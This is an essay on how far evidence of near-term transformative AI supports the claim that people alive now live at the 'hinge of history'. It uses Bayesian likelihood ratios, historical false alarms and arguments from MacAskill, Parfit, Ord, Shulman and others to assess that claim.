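# How strongly evidence of imminent transformative AI supports the claim that we live at the hinge of history

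## The hinge hypothesis and the three claims AI evidence must support

The hinge of history hypothesis says that people alive now can do more to shape the long-run future than people at other times can. The name comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". The hypothesis matters most to people who want to do good over the very long term and must decide whether to use their money and effort now or pass them on to successors. Its defenders now point above all to artificial intelligence. AI systems are improving quickly, many forecasters expect AI to remake the economy within decades, and how such AI arrives might determine much of what follows. Even if this evidence about AI is strong, it may support the hinge hypothesis only weakly.

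### Parfit's claim and two ways it could be true

Parfit made the claim at least three times. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, largely in passing. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he sketched reasons. The world had never changed so fast, and people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy. At the Oxford Union in 2015 he went further, saying it seemed fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. In that case, he said, the present may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only humans could found a civilisation that fills a galaxy for billions of years, and they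 could still fail.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collected these passages and noted that Parfit hardly argued for the claim. Parfit's one argument, in the 2015 talk, is that a single catastrophe, such as a large asteroid impact, can end a civilisation on one planet, and that the danger falls once people live in several places.

MacAskill describes two worldviews on which Parfit would be right. One is the Time of Perils, a name he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens give humanity the means to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to hold back, but within a few centuries people become wise enough or settle other planets, and the risk falls permanently. A period of high risk is not necessarily a hinge. If the risk will be even higher in 2300, then 2300 matters more. If it stays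 high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and if nobody can lower it, it has no bearing on what anyone should do.

The other worldview is Value Lock-In, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. A value lock-in is an event after which one set of values or institutions controls the future for a very long time. In the version Bostrom and Yudkowsky popularized, an AI system improves its own intelligence, perhaps within days or weeks, until it surpasses all of humanity. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then determine what happens to the reachable universe.

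AI is central to the second worldview by definition, but it also accounts for much of the danger in the first, the Time of Perils. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk of this century at about one in six, and attributed almost two thirds of that to superintelligent AI with the wrong goals.

### Eventful, pivotal, and open to influence

An eventful era is a period of large, fast change, whether or not the change lasts or settles anything. A pivotal era settles much of the long-run future, even if no one alive then could knowingly steer it. Leverage at a given time is the expected good done by spending one more unit of resources directly at that time.

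MacAskill calls leverage "influentialness" and distinguishes it from pivotality. He gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. That person lived at a pivotal time but had almost no leverage, because leverage depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. It does not depend on whether people act. Someone who foresaw in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, had enormous leverage even if they did nothing.

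Leverage is also measured per unit of resources. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) tests for it by asking which period's altruist you would rather give an extra unit of resources, if they had to spend it on direct work rather than invest it. By that test, the twentieth century could have mattered more overall than the seventeenth and still have offered less leverage, because about five times as many people were shaping it.

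The condition about investing is there because an altruist can invest money now and give more later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return exceeds the world economy's growth rate by one percentage point, the money's share of the economy also grows sevenfold. An altruist who cares about all future times equally therefore always has a reason to save, which only unusually good present opportunities can outweigh.

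This choice between spending and saving determines which version of the hypothesis is worth assessing. MacAskill's main formulation compares people alive now with everyone who will ever live, "a truly astronomical number" of people. But people today can't pass resources to the past, and perhaps can't pass them a million years ahead. From here on, the hinge hypothesis, or H, is the claim that people alive now have more leverage over the long-run future than people at other times, especially later times to which they could pass resources. MacAskill considers a similar claim that looks only at the next thousand years. He grants that it is much more plausible at the outset than his main formulation, but still doubts it. Both H and this claim are bolder than Parfit's claim about "the next few centuries" because they single out people alive now. If the decisive moment comes in 2200, Parfit was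 right but H is false, and altruists today should save.

H also leaves open whether humanity survives. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that MacAskill's grand version makes a vast future part of the claim, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to work against extinction, which is the reverse of what Parfit had in mind. Mogensen also found no clear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting new altruists as investment, yet treats shaping lasting values through religious institutions as possibly direct influence. H has the same problem, since training a researcher who will work on AI safety five years from now could count as either.

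### Bayes' rule and the starting probabilities

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move someone who starts from a given probability. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 1 in 5 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

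Suppose a kitchen catches fire on one evening in a thousand. The smoke alarm goes off on 99% of evenings with a fire and on 1% of evenings without one, when somebody burns the toast. The likelihood ratio is 99, so the alarm raises the odds of a fire from 1:999 to 99:999, which is still a probability of only about 9%. A more sensitive alarm would hardly help, since this one already detects nearly every fire. An alarm that went off on just one fireless evening in a thousand would raise the probability to about 50%.

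A false alarm here is evidence of a hinge, or of imminent machine intelligence, that convinces informed people when neither is near. How often such false alarms occur matters as much as how impressive the evidence looks. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05) has a likelihood ratio of around 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. He puts the ratio for the apparent evidence of a hinge at 100 or less.

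The starting probabilities on offer differ enormously. MacAskill favours a uniform prior, which treats every century, or every person, as equally likely to be the most influential. In 2019 he took a trillion years as the outer limit for civilisation, gave it a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, and so arrived at an expected million centuries and a prior of 1 in 1 million for this one, or 1 in 100,000 if the hinge must fall in the first tenth of the span. In the later chapter he counted people and asked for the chance of being among the million most influential. With a hundred trillion people to come that is 1 in 100 million, and with a trillion trillion, which a modest settlement of the galaxy would allow, it is 1 in a million trillion. Ord, in a comment under the 2019 essay, proposed a prior that declines with time, because extinction or lock-in can happen only once and an early occurrence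 rules out a later one. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that such an event comes in the next period after *n* periods without it. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the coming century is about 1 in 2,000. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, and if lives rather than centuries are the unit, the chance is about 1 in 20. (Ord's preferred variant of the rule halves both figures.)

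Ord objected that MacAskill's uniform prior leaves almost no room for extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, whatever the dangers look like. MacAskill replied that Ord's declining prior depends heavily on when the count begins, and Ord conceded that someone using its simplest form would have expected the event long ago. Their figures also measure different things. Ord's give the probability that a pivotal event occurs, while MacAskill's give the probability that we are the most influential people. These can differ because a pivotal event could occur that nobody alive now can affect.

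In 2020, MacAskill restated his 2019 prior: given that civilisation lasts *n* centuries, the chance that this one is the most influential is 1/*n*. The condition matters because, as Mogensen showed, the right quantity on a uniform prior is the average of 1/*N* over all possible sizes *N* of the future population, not 1 divided by the average size. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone gives people alive now a chance of about 1 in 77,000 of being among the million most influential people from now on, about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lowest figure. But the gain comes almost entirely from futures that end soon. MacAskill prefers to ask how likely it is both that we live at the hinge and that the future is enormous, since his opponents hold that wise action now would secure both.

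Much of the disagreement about evidence is a disagreement about these priors. Someone who starts at 1 in 20 needs a likelihood ratio of about 2 to reach a probability of 1 in 10, which is less than the ratio for the barely significant trial. The ratio must be about 220 for someone who starts at 1 in 2,000, about 11,000 for someone who starts at 1 in 100,000, and about 11 million for someone who starts at 1 in 100 million.

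### From AI evidence to the hinge

Evidence about AI reaches H through three claims. T is the claim that transformative AI is near, where transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. D is the claim that its arrival settles the long-run future. The arrival is the AI transition, the period in which people first build transformative AI and it spreads. L is the claim that people now have exceptional leverage over how that future turns out. The probability that all three hold is a product:

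P(T and D and L) = P(T) × P(D given T) × P(L given T and D)

H could also be true for another reason, such as a pandemic that only this generation can prevent, so the product measures only the AI case for H.

Benchmark scores, investment figures and expert forecasts are mainly evidence about T. For illustration, someone who is 90% sure of T and gives 30% to each of the other two claims gets a product of about 8%. If new evidence then makes T certain, the product rises to 9%. Once T is likely, further news that AI is close can add very little unless it is also evidence about D or L.

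T can be true while D is false. AI might change work, wealth and war this century roughly as much as steam and factories did in the nineteenth, yet leave the distant future open. The decisive moment might then be the settlement of other solar systems, one of several later hinges that MacAskill listed in 2019. If governments auctioned whole systems and most buyers cared little about returns thousands of years away, a patient altruist with savings could acquire vast influence cheaply.

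D can hold while L fails. Suppose the AI transition settles everything, but the outcome depends on design choices that a few engineers will make in the final year, in systems nobody has yet conceived. Money and effort spent today would not affect those choices. MacAskill made the general point in his reply to Ord that even if a lock-in is likely, the right policy is to save if people now cannot affect it and later people can.

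That case also shows how D changes the comparison inside H. If the transition closes the future, people who live after it have little leverage, so the only later times that could rival the present are the years just before it. A near transition does not by itself show that the present has more leverage than those years. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that Forethought published and describes as rough, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines "leverage" as the expected impact of a strategy in a given world, which is not quite the same as the leverage of a given year. An early date favours acting in that world because the problem is more neglected and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. A later date gives people time to gather resources and to understand what they are doing. On balance,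 Forethought judges that direct work against takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives near the short end of a range of two to ten years, that funding has the most near the long end, and that efforts to improve the future in worlds without a takeover have the most if AI is more than ten years off.

MacAskill has changed his view on T. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that he now takes seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, and that detailed reasoning about mechanisms had recently predicted events better than the assumption that the present is not special. This change is only indirectly relevant to L.

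We can also reason backwards from H. MacAskill pointed out that anyone who finds H too improbable must also reject the Bostrom and Yudkowsky story that leads to it. Someone who starts with a tiny prior for H, and still finds it improbable after seeing strong evidence for T, must consider D or L improbable and should be able to say which.

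## The likelihood ratio of living in a time that seems pivotal

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimates the likelihood ratio for the hinge hypothesis given "seeming evidence", meaning anything that would strike people as a good sign that they live at the hinge. He reasons that we would certainly have such evidence if we did live at the hinge, so its probability in that case is about 1. He puts its probability if we don't at about 0.01, which would be right if just one century in the past 10,000 years had given its people strong-seeming evidence of this kind. The resulting ratio of 100 raises a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thinks one century in a hundred is a conservative count, so he treats 100 as an upper limit on the ratio.

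That cap doesn't depend on how striking the evidence is. The top of the ratio is a probability and can't exceed 1, so

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ P(evidence if H is false)

If people who don't live at the hinge would see such evidence 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is at most 100. At 10% it is at most 10, and at 50% at most 2. Someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 needs a ratio of about 11,000 to reach 1 in 10, so false alarms would have to occur in fewer than one in 11,000 cases. The past 10,000 years contain only a hundred centuries, which are too few to establish a rate that low.

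### The chance of seeing the evidence at a real hinge

The first probability is close to 1 largely because MacAskill defines leverage as depending on knowledge. A time has exceptional leverage only if some people understand a good deal about what is at stake, and those people will usually have evidence that their time is special. The probability would be lower if the definition used pivotality alone, since a pivotal century could pass without anyone noticing.

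Still, people can know how to do a great deal of good without knowing whether a later generation could do more. The 2019 essay quotes John Adams, the second American president, as a possible exception to the rule that people in the past knew too little to see how influential their time was. Adams wrote that the institutions his generation was making "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that if they began wrong, only an accident could put them right. He could have acted on that belief without any view about the twenty-first century. One commenter under the essay argued that if the starting probability is very low and the available evidence is weak, even people who do live at the hinge shouldn't believe that they do.

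So perhaps the first probability is one half, which would cut the ratio from 100 to 50. A mistake about the rate of false alarms would matter much more, because plausible estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Counting the false alarms

MacAskill's list of momentous periods suggests that a false-alarm probability of 1% is too low. He names the times of Moses, Buddha, Christ, Mohammed and other religious leaders, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the industrial revolution, and the two world wars, and he adds that history has forgotten countless other events that must have seemed momentous. If we count one century for each religious founder he names, one more for those he doesn't, and every century from the sixteenth to the twentieth for the rest, we get ten centuries out of a hundred. The false-alarm probability is then 10% and the likelihood ratio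 is at most 10, so someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 ends at about 1 in 10,000 at most.

Counting people instead of centuries, as MacAskill does in his later chapter, might raise the figure further, because half of those ten centuries fall after 1500, when far more people were alive. But most people in those ten centuries knew little about events elsewhere. For example, few inhabitants of the Roman Empire had heard of Jesus during his lifetime. MacAskill says only that the events might have seemed like good evidence to observers "had they thought about it", so his list is of times when people could have called their own time pivotal, though many didn't.

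In the third century BC, Li Si, a philosopher and official of the Chinese state of Qin, urged his king to destroy the rival lords at once and unify the world. "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages," he wrote. MacAskill quotes him to illustrate salience, the tendency to give too much weight to events close at hand because they are easier to see than distant ones. It is hard to say whether Li Si raised a false alarm. Qin did conquer its rivals, and emperors ruled China, with interruptions, until 1912. The moment was decisive for China, so he was wrong only if he meant the whole future of humanity. He may also have exaggerated, since he was trying to persuade the king to go to war.

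Several commenters on the 2019 essay doubted that false alarms about the whole world have been common. One thought, but had no quotations or statistics to show, that most people before modern times believed the world either stood still or went round in circles whatever anyone did, and that they were right. Another pointed out that a fair number of sects have expected the end of the age, while the idea of systematic progress is new and arose when progress itself became noticeable. People frequently exaggerated about local events, such as how long a new dynasty would last, but often this was propaganda that outsiders need not have believed. This commenter thought that how common false alarms are depends largely on where today's expectations about AI come from. If they have the same causes as the expectations of religious sects, the sects should be counted and false alarms are frequent. If they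 come from secular scholarly opinion, the relevant cases are those in which scholars became convinced that the world was about to change permanently, and there are far fewer of those.

Some scholars noticed rapid change and weren't alarmed. A third commenter cited the Roman poet Lucretius and Isaac Newton, who both saw that many inventions were recent. Lucretius inferred that the world was young. Newton apparently inferred that the rate of invention was quite ordinary and that humanity was young because comets regularly wiped out intelligent species. MacAskill replied that such cases show only that people also miss special times, which is no reason to trust them when they think they have found one. This reply seems too quick, because if neither man lived at the hinge, both were right not to announce it. An estimate of how often people raise false alarms should also count the times when informed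 people looked at fast change and stayed calm.

Based on the past alone, the false-alarm probability is perhaps 1% to 10%. How much the difference matters depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 million ends at 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million and disbelieves H either way. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a response to MacAskill's chapter, suggests a far higher starting point. If altruists can pass resources only 1,000 years ahead, and about 20 of those years are the right time to spend them, the chance that we are living in those 20 years is 1 in 50. This prior suits H better than one spread over a million centuries, because H mainly compares the present with later times that our resources could reach. Starting from 1 in 50, a likelihood ratio of 100 gives a probability of about 67%, and a ratio of 10 gives about 17%.

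How a patient altruist should respond to an alarm that is probably false also depends on how often alarms occur. Suppose the chance that the hinge falls in a given decade is normally one in a million, and new evidence raises it to 1% for this decade. A commenter argued that if such evidence appears only once in thousands of years, it may be right to drop everything and act, since nobody can expect a better-supported occasion for a very long time. If it appears every few generations, spending everything on the first alarm leaves nothing for the next. MacAskill accepted the logic but could hardly imagine assigning a 1% chance to this decade while being confident that each of the next 99 decades would deserve a much lower one.

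### The comparison with a clinical trial

MacAskill compares the case for a hinge with a barely significant trial, using a likelihood ratio of about 3 for the trial. That is smaller than many people expect, because a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable this particular result is if the drug works than if it doesn't, and a result right on the threshold isn't very probable even for a drug that works well. MacAskill takes the figure of 3 from a 2018 paper by Benjamin and colleagues, and the convention that a ratio of 100 is "decisive" from the statistician Harold Jeffreys.

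A footnote in MacAskill's chapter wrongly defines the Bayes factor as P(hypothesis given evidence) ÷ P(not-hypothesis given evidence). That ratio is the odds after the evidence, which depend on the prior odds. The Bayes factor is P(evidence given hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence given not-hypothesis). In the 2019 estimate, the Bayes factor is 100, while the quantity in the footnote is about 0.001. MacAskill's calculations use the correct definition, so his argument is unaffected, but a reader who relied on the footnote couldn't reproduce them.

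The comparison is less persuasive than it looks because it uses as its benchmark the weakest result that researchers normally call significant, and single observations are often much stronger evidence. In MacAskill's own example, the chance of dealing any particular sequence from a shuffled pack of 52 cards is about 1 in 10^68, yet one look at the cards is enough to believe in the sequence. A ratio of 10 million, which he calls extraordinarily strong evidence, is tiny by comparison. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence also multiply, so five independent trials with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 243.

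MacAskill has a better reason for capping the likelihood ratio. He calls a claim fishy when another explanation, not wildly improbable itself, would make the same evidence likely. If a deck of cards comes out in perfect order, for example, the natural conclusion is that nobody shuffled it. For the hinge, the other explanation is bad reasoning. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to find the danger large. People have also often overrated the dangers of new technology. The 2019 essay lists nuclear power, genetically modified crops, trains and bicycles as examples, though MacAskill says these are only anecdotes. If there is a 1% chance that people like us would convince themselves they live at the hinge when they don't, the ratio can't exceed 100, however good their argument seems to them.

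A commenter under the 2019 essay turned this into a small model with three possible reasons why we seem to be at the hinge: we are (starting probability 0.1%), we have fallen for wrong but convincing arguments (1%), or we live in a simulation of a famous era that our descendants run (10%). If any of these were true, we would be certain to seem to be at the hinge. Observing that we do therefore raises all three probabilities about ninefold, to roughly 1%, 9% and 90%. Without the simulation, the probabilities are about 9% for a real hinge and 91% for wrong arguments. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but in both versions error remains ten times as probable as a real hinge, because both explanations predict the appearance equally well. Only evidence that is more likely at a real hinge than under mistaken reasoning can shift that ratio toward a real hinge.

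In his chapter, MacAskill also criticized the arguments for a hinge as informal, because they mostly didn't rest on data, trends or well-understood mechanisms, and few outside critics had examined them closely. This criticism is now weaker for T, the claim that transformative AI is near, because forecasters can use measured performance and its trend. It still applies to D and L, because nobody has observed a permanent lock-in or measured how far a unit of effort today would alter one.

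### How finely to describe the evidence

So far we have treated the evidence as one vague fact, that our time seems pivotal, which gives a likelihood ratio between 10 and 100. Plenty of people could have said the same of their own time in 1520 or 1945. We also know that machines now do much of the skilled work people do and get better at it every month, which hardly anyone before the 2020s could truthfully have said. In principle we should use this detail, since we should use everything we know. But we can't estimate the chance of a false alarm by counting earlier centuries that fit the more specific description, because there are none, and the count would wrongly imply that false alarms are impossible and the ratio is infinite.

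Probability theory gives the exact effect of adding a detail. Call the vague evidence E and the detail M, for machines. Then

ratio for E and M together = ratio for E × P(M given E and H) ÷ P(M given E and not H)

The last part is the likelihood ratio of the detail, M, among times that already seem pivotal. If M is just as common in false alarms as at real hinges, it doesn't change the odds that such a time is a real hinge, however rare M is. For example, the leading AI companies have offices in San Francisco, which was true in no earlier century. But there is no reason to expect real hinges to involve San Francisco more often than false alarms do, so this detail isn't evidence either way.

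Machines that do skilled work are different, because there are reasons to think they could settle the future or give a few people unusual power over it. Suppose, for illustration, that E has a likelihood ratio of 10. Perhaps 30% of real hinges involve such machines, and the rest involve a war, a pandemic or the founding of a world government. If the machines also appear in 3% of false alarms, M has a ratio of 10 and the combined ratio is 100. If they appear in 15% of false alarms, M has a ratio of 2 and the combined ratio is 20. Adding M to the description makes the evidence less probable whether or not H is true, and it strengthens the case for H only to the extent that it lowers the probability by a larger factor if H is false than if H is true.

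The 30% is the estimate most vulnerable to hindsight. Someone who has watched AI advance may feel that a hinge would obviously involve AI, and write 100% instead. That replaces H with a narrower hypothesis, that we live at a hinge caused by AI. It is legitimate to do this, but the narrower hypothesis needs its own prior. If 30% of possible hinges involve AI, then a prior of 1 in 100,000 for H becomes 0.3 in 100,000 for an AI hinge, which cancels the gain from raising 30% to 100%.

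It is similarly easy to underestimate the false-alarm probability by focusing on unprecedented features. In 1945, for example, a single bomb could destroy a city for the first time. People in most of MacAskill's momentous centuries could also have found something unprecedented about their own time. If technology keeps advancing, every century will have such a feature, so finding one is nearly as likely when the hinge lies ahead as when it has arrived. One commenter took this as a point against scepticism, arguing that if each era has more influence on the future than the last, people who call their own time ordinary are always wrong. MacAskill answered that later generations would then have more influence still, so we should save resources for them.

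A good safeguard is to ask whether anyone chose the detail before it came true. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two pioneers of computing, had identified possible risks from machine intelligence by the 1960s, so nobody picked AI out of 2020s news to fit a theory. But it wasn't the only candidate. Commenters under the 2019 essay recalled that scientists had worried about germ warfare since the early twentieth century and that the Foresight Institute, a group of futurists, focused on nanotechnology in the late 1980s. Suppose thoughtful people had named ten possible hinges in advance, and each had an independent 1% chance of seeming close in a century that wasn't the hinge. The chance that at least one would seem close is then nearly 10%, so the ceiling on the ratio falls from 100 to about 10. That correction applies when the evidence is that some predicted hinge seems near. Someone who had singled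 out AI in advance as by far the most likely candidate could fairly claim a higher ratio.

MacAskill himself describes our time in more detail when he thinks the details bear on leverage. In a footnote to the 2019 essay, he puts his own probability, after the evidence, between 0.1% and 1%, a range he says feels "very made-up and very unstable". Starting from 1 in 100,000, this requires a likelihood ratio between 100 and about 1,000, so the upper end is ten times his own limit. He reaches this range by adding that we live early in history, on a single planet, at a time of unusually fast growth. Few people in a long future would share those features, and each gives some reason to expect unusual influence. His limit of 100 therefore applies only to the bare fact that a time seems pivotal, and defenders of H may add details about AI that meet the same two conditions.

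Defenders of H can't take the false-alarm probability for those details directly from the historical record. Laplace's rule, applied to a hundred centuries without machines that do skilled work, gives about a 1 in 102 chance of them in the next century, which would bring the ceiling on the likelihood ratio back to roughly 100. But that calculation treats the twenty-first century as no more likely to produce such machines than the fifth. A century that begins with computers is much more likely to produce them, whether or not it is the hinge, so the true figure could be well above 1%. To get a figure well below 1%, a defender of H would have to explain why capable AI would rarely appear in our lifetimes if the hinge came later.

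## What we would expect to see if the hinge came later

The hinge hypothesis can be false in several different ways, and in most of them AI would look much as it does now. The AI evidence is that machines do a good deal of skilled work and are improving quickly, and that this has convinced many informed people that transformative AI is at most a few decades away. If AI is the hinge and the hinge is near, we would almost certainly see this evidence. How strongly it supports the hypothesis depends on how likely we would be to see it if the hinge came at another time.

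### When AI is real and the hinge is later

Suppose transformative AI arrives in the 2030s and changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that three more revolutions of the same size follow before civilisation takes a lasting form. Forecasters in the 2020s would see the same test scores, investment and trends as they would if AI were about to settle everything, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two possibilities. Even if transformative AI is coming this century, whether this century is the most important one depends on how many comparable revolutions are still to come. If nothing else distinguishes the revolutions, the chance that AI's has the most leverage is 1 in 4 if three more follow it, and 1 in 20 if nineteen do.

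Defenders can answer that AI may speed up research so much that many of the later revolutions also happen this century. This century would then be the most important even if some later invention mattered more than AI, just as the millennium that began with steam power might be the most important whether steam or AI matters more. This argument supports a claim about centuries better than it supports H, which is about people alive now. If the next revolutions come in the 2070s, the people of that decade may be able to steer them and so have more leverage than anyone has today. The premise is also uncertain, since people could build transformative AI this century and still not discover most technology until later centuries.

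In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill rejects falling back on the weaker claim that our time is among the most influential, if not the most. He says that, before we look at any evidence, a place in the top ten is ten times as likely as first place but still very unlikely. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* points out that the difference between the two claims also affects whether altruists should save.

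MacAskill lists five candidates for a later hinge:

- a final world war that leaves a single global culture
- the victory of one religion over atheism and all its rivals
- a world government whose constitution lasts, or shapes how some other lock-in happens
- the settlement of other solar systems
- the settlement of other galaxies

He argues that influence over new territory can be cheap. The United States paid $15 million for the Louisiana Purchase, which is now 23% of its land. Alaska cost about $120 million in today's money and has an economy of $54 billion a year. He also thinks that if the hinge lies ahead, it will probably come about for reasons nobody has thought of yet.

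The AI evidence would be unsurprising even if the hinge came later, whether with the settlement of other solar systems, a world government or a final war. People who could settle other solar systems would very likely have built capable machines first, so their civilisation would probably have passed through a period like ours. A world government or a final war doesn't require AI, but neither makes AI progress in the 2020s less likely.

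In a passage from *The Abolition of Man* that MacAskill quotes, the writer C. S. Lewis explained how lock-in could happen. He argued that an age with the power to make its descendants what it pleases would dominate every later age. He imagined this as "one dominant age—let us suppose the hundredth century A.D." The date was only a supposition, but someone could accept all of Lewis's reasoning, watch AI improve, and still expect the dominant age to come thousands of years from now.

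A later hinge must also offer more leverage per unit of resources than the present does, which counts against the more distant candidates. In a comment on the 2019 essay, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that if settling the solar system and settling other galaxies are about equally likely to bring a lock-in, but billions of times as many people are alive for the second, each of those people has far less influence. MacAskill accepted that small populations favour early times but thought Shulman had overstated the point. He suggested that perhaps nobody can steer the distant future better than a "dart-throwing chimp" until computers are the size of solar systems, in which case the most influential people would live in a very crowded era.

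Even if the greatest hinge comes later, people have to survive until then. One commenter imagined a 1% risk of extinction this century and a 10% risk in the next, and argued that we should still spend somewhat more on the earlier risk than that ratio suggests. Another called reducing extinction risk "the mother of all punting strategies", because it leaves every later decision to later people. A third replied that work which greatly helped the people of the most influential century, by making sure they exist, would also help every other future generation, which would make our own time quite influential after all. So work on AI risk may be worthwhile even if the hinge comes later, but we can't tell from the AI evidence whether it will.

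### Stalled progress, a past hinge, and no hinge at all

AI progress might also stall. Systems could stay roughly as capable as they are now for a century or more, and forecasters who expect transformative AI soon would be wrong. Current evidence counts against this possibility only to a limited extent. Progress up to today rules out a stall that began in 2023, but we would have exactly the same evidence now if a stall were going to begin in 2028. Today's AI systems are therefore evidence against a later stall only if their record shows something about the obstacles ahead.

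A commenter on the forum post *the basic argument for ai safety* argued that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress and in which a fair number of experts are worried. The commenter thought it unlikely to arrive before such signs or centuries after them, and suspected that if it took more than a century, nobody could build it at all. If this is right, a long future would contain few centuries in which AI seemed close but wasn't. However, this is a judgement about how technologies arrive, and there are too few similar historical cases to test it.

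The hinge may instead be behind us. Shulman thought it quite plausible that an altruist in 1960 could have done much more than one today to reduce the long-run risk of extinction, because hardly anyone was working on the problem then. MacAskill's candidates for a past hinge include the age of hunter-gatherers, the writing of the American constitution and the Cold War. Another commenter gave a 20% chance that the most influential moment is past and a 1% chance that it falls in the next ten centuries, based only on the number of people in each generation and the assumption that the future is big. The commenter then raised these figures to more than 50% and to 2%, because causes act only on later events.

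None of this makes today's AI evidence less likely. If the Cold War was the hinge, AI could still follow, and so could forecasts that exaggerate what it will settle. But a past hinge leaves H open, because H mainly compares the present with later times and so depends on whether leverage falls from now on. If it does, we have less leverage than people in the past had but more than anyone after us. One commenter was unsure whether leverage will fall but thought the chance was arguably above 5%.

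There may also be no decisive era. Some period must have the most leverage, but one commenter objected that a peak only 1.5 times the average isn't much of a hinge. The commenter thought a great deal depends on whether values and power ever settle into a steady state. If they drift indefinitely, as they have so far, there is no strong reason to expect a peak. They might also settle slowly, for instance through a gradual move towards world government, with no single decisive moment. AI could transform every industry in such a world, and the evidence that it was coming would be just as good.

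### Simulations of a famous century

A stranger possibility is that we live in a computer simulation of a famous period. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the classic simulation argument in episode *#152* of the 80,000 Hours podcast. If most civilisations go on to run many simulations of their own past, then most beings who think they live in such a past are in a simulation. Carlsmith prefers a somewhat different version but has found no particular rebuttal to this one.

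MacAskill applies the simulation argument to the hinge. Our descendants would probably simulate the most influential period far more often than other periods, just as historians now study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. If AI was the hinge, evidence of imminent transformative AI would appear in many of these simulations. So the stronger our evidence for a hinge seems, the more we should suspect that we are in a simulation. Work on extinction risk would matter much less there, because a simulation's future is probably short, and prolonging it adds no experience overall if its makers would run another one afterwards. MacAskill is reluctant to rely on this argument, and prefers the more mundane explanation that some of the arguments for a hinge aren't very strong.

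His commenters found weaknesses in it too. One, a software engineer, thought simulations were wildly improbable to begin with, in which case the appearance of a hinge wouldn't make one probable. Another warned against counting the same evidence twice. Many people already believe in simulations partly because early humans would be interesting to simulate, and the hinge argument relies on much the same reason.

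Shulman grants that there may be many simulations but argues that the original people could still have nearly all the influence. Suppose people at the hinge can influence 10^60 future people, and simulators later re-run their lives 10^50 times. Each simulated copy can affect only its own life. If all the copies make the same decision as the original, the original's influence accounts for nearly everything at stake, and the copies' lives account for about one part in ten billion. People who seem to be at the hinge should therefore act as if they really are, even if they are probably simulated. Shulman added that this might fail if simulations were so numerous that they held most of the value in history. A paper by the essayist Brian Tomasik, recommended by one commenter, argues that simulations either greatly reduce the expected value of work for the far future or greatly increase that of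 work for the near term.

MacAskill agreed that the right actions might well stay the same, but he wasn't sure. Shulman's other figures show why. He supposed that people in an ordinary period influence 10^55 future people and have 10^42 simulated copies. If we multiply each influence by the chance of being the original, we get 10^10 for the hinge and 10^13 for the ordinary period. By this calculation we should act as if we lived in the ordinary period, because someone there is much more likely to be the original. A commenter objected that this treats each person's choice as separate from those of the copies. Someone setting a policy in advance for everyone in the same situation would choose what is best for the original at the hinge, who exists no matter how many copies there are. That seems the better way to decide, so the simulation argument makes H less probable but doesn't greatly change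 what we should do.

### Counting alarms instead of centuries

We can use a small model with illustrative numbers to see which of these disagreements affect the probability of H. Civilisation lasts *N* = 10,000 centuries, and we assume that we are equally likely to be living in any of them. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption, and MacAskill's uniform prior follows from it. The AI transition happens in one century. In *k* = 3 other centuries, people have equally convincing evidence that the transition is near but are wrong. The chance that the century of the AI transition is also the hinge is *q* = 0.2. The remaining 80% is the chance that the hinge falls in any other century, including those with a world government, the settlement of space or something nobody has imagined.

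Before we look at the evidence, the probability that our century is the hinge is 1 in 10,000. The AI evidence then tells us that we live in one of four centuries. There is a 1 in 4 chance that ours is the one with the real transition, and a 20% chance that the real transition is the hinge:

P(H given the evidence) ≈ *q* ÷ (1 + *k*) = 0.2 ÷ 4 = 5%

This ignores the roughly 0.006% chance that one of the false alarms falls in a century that is the hinge for some other reason.

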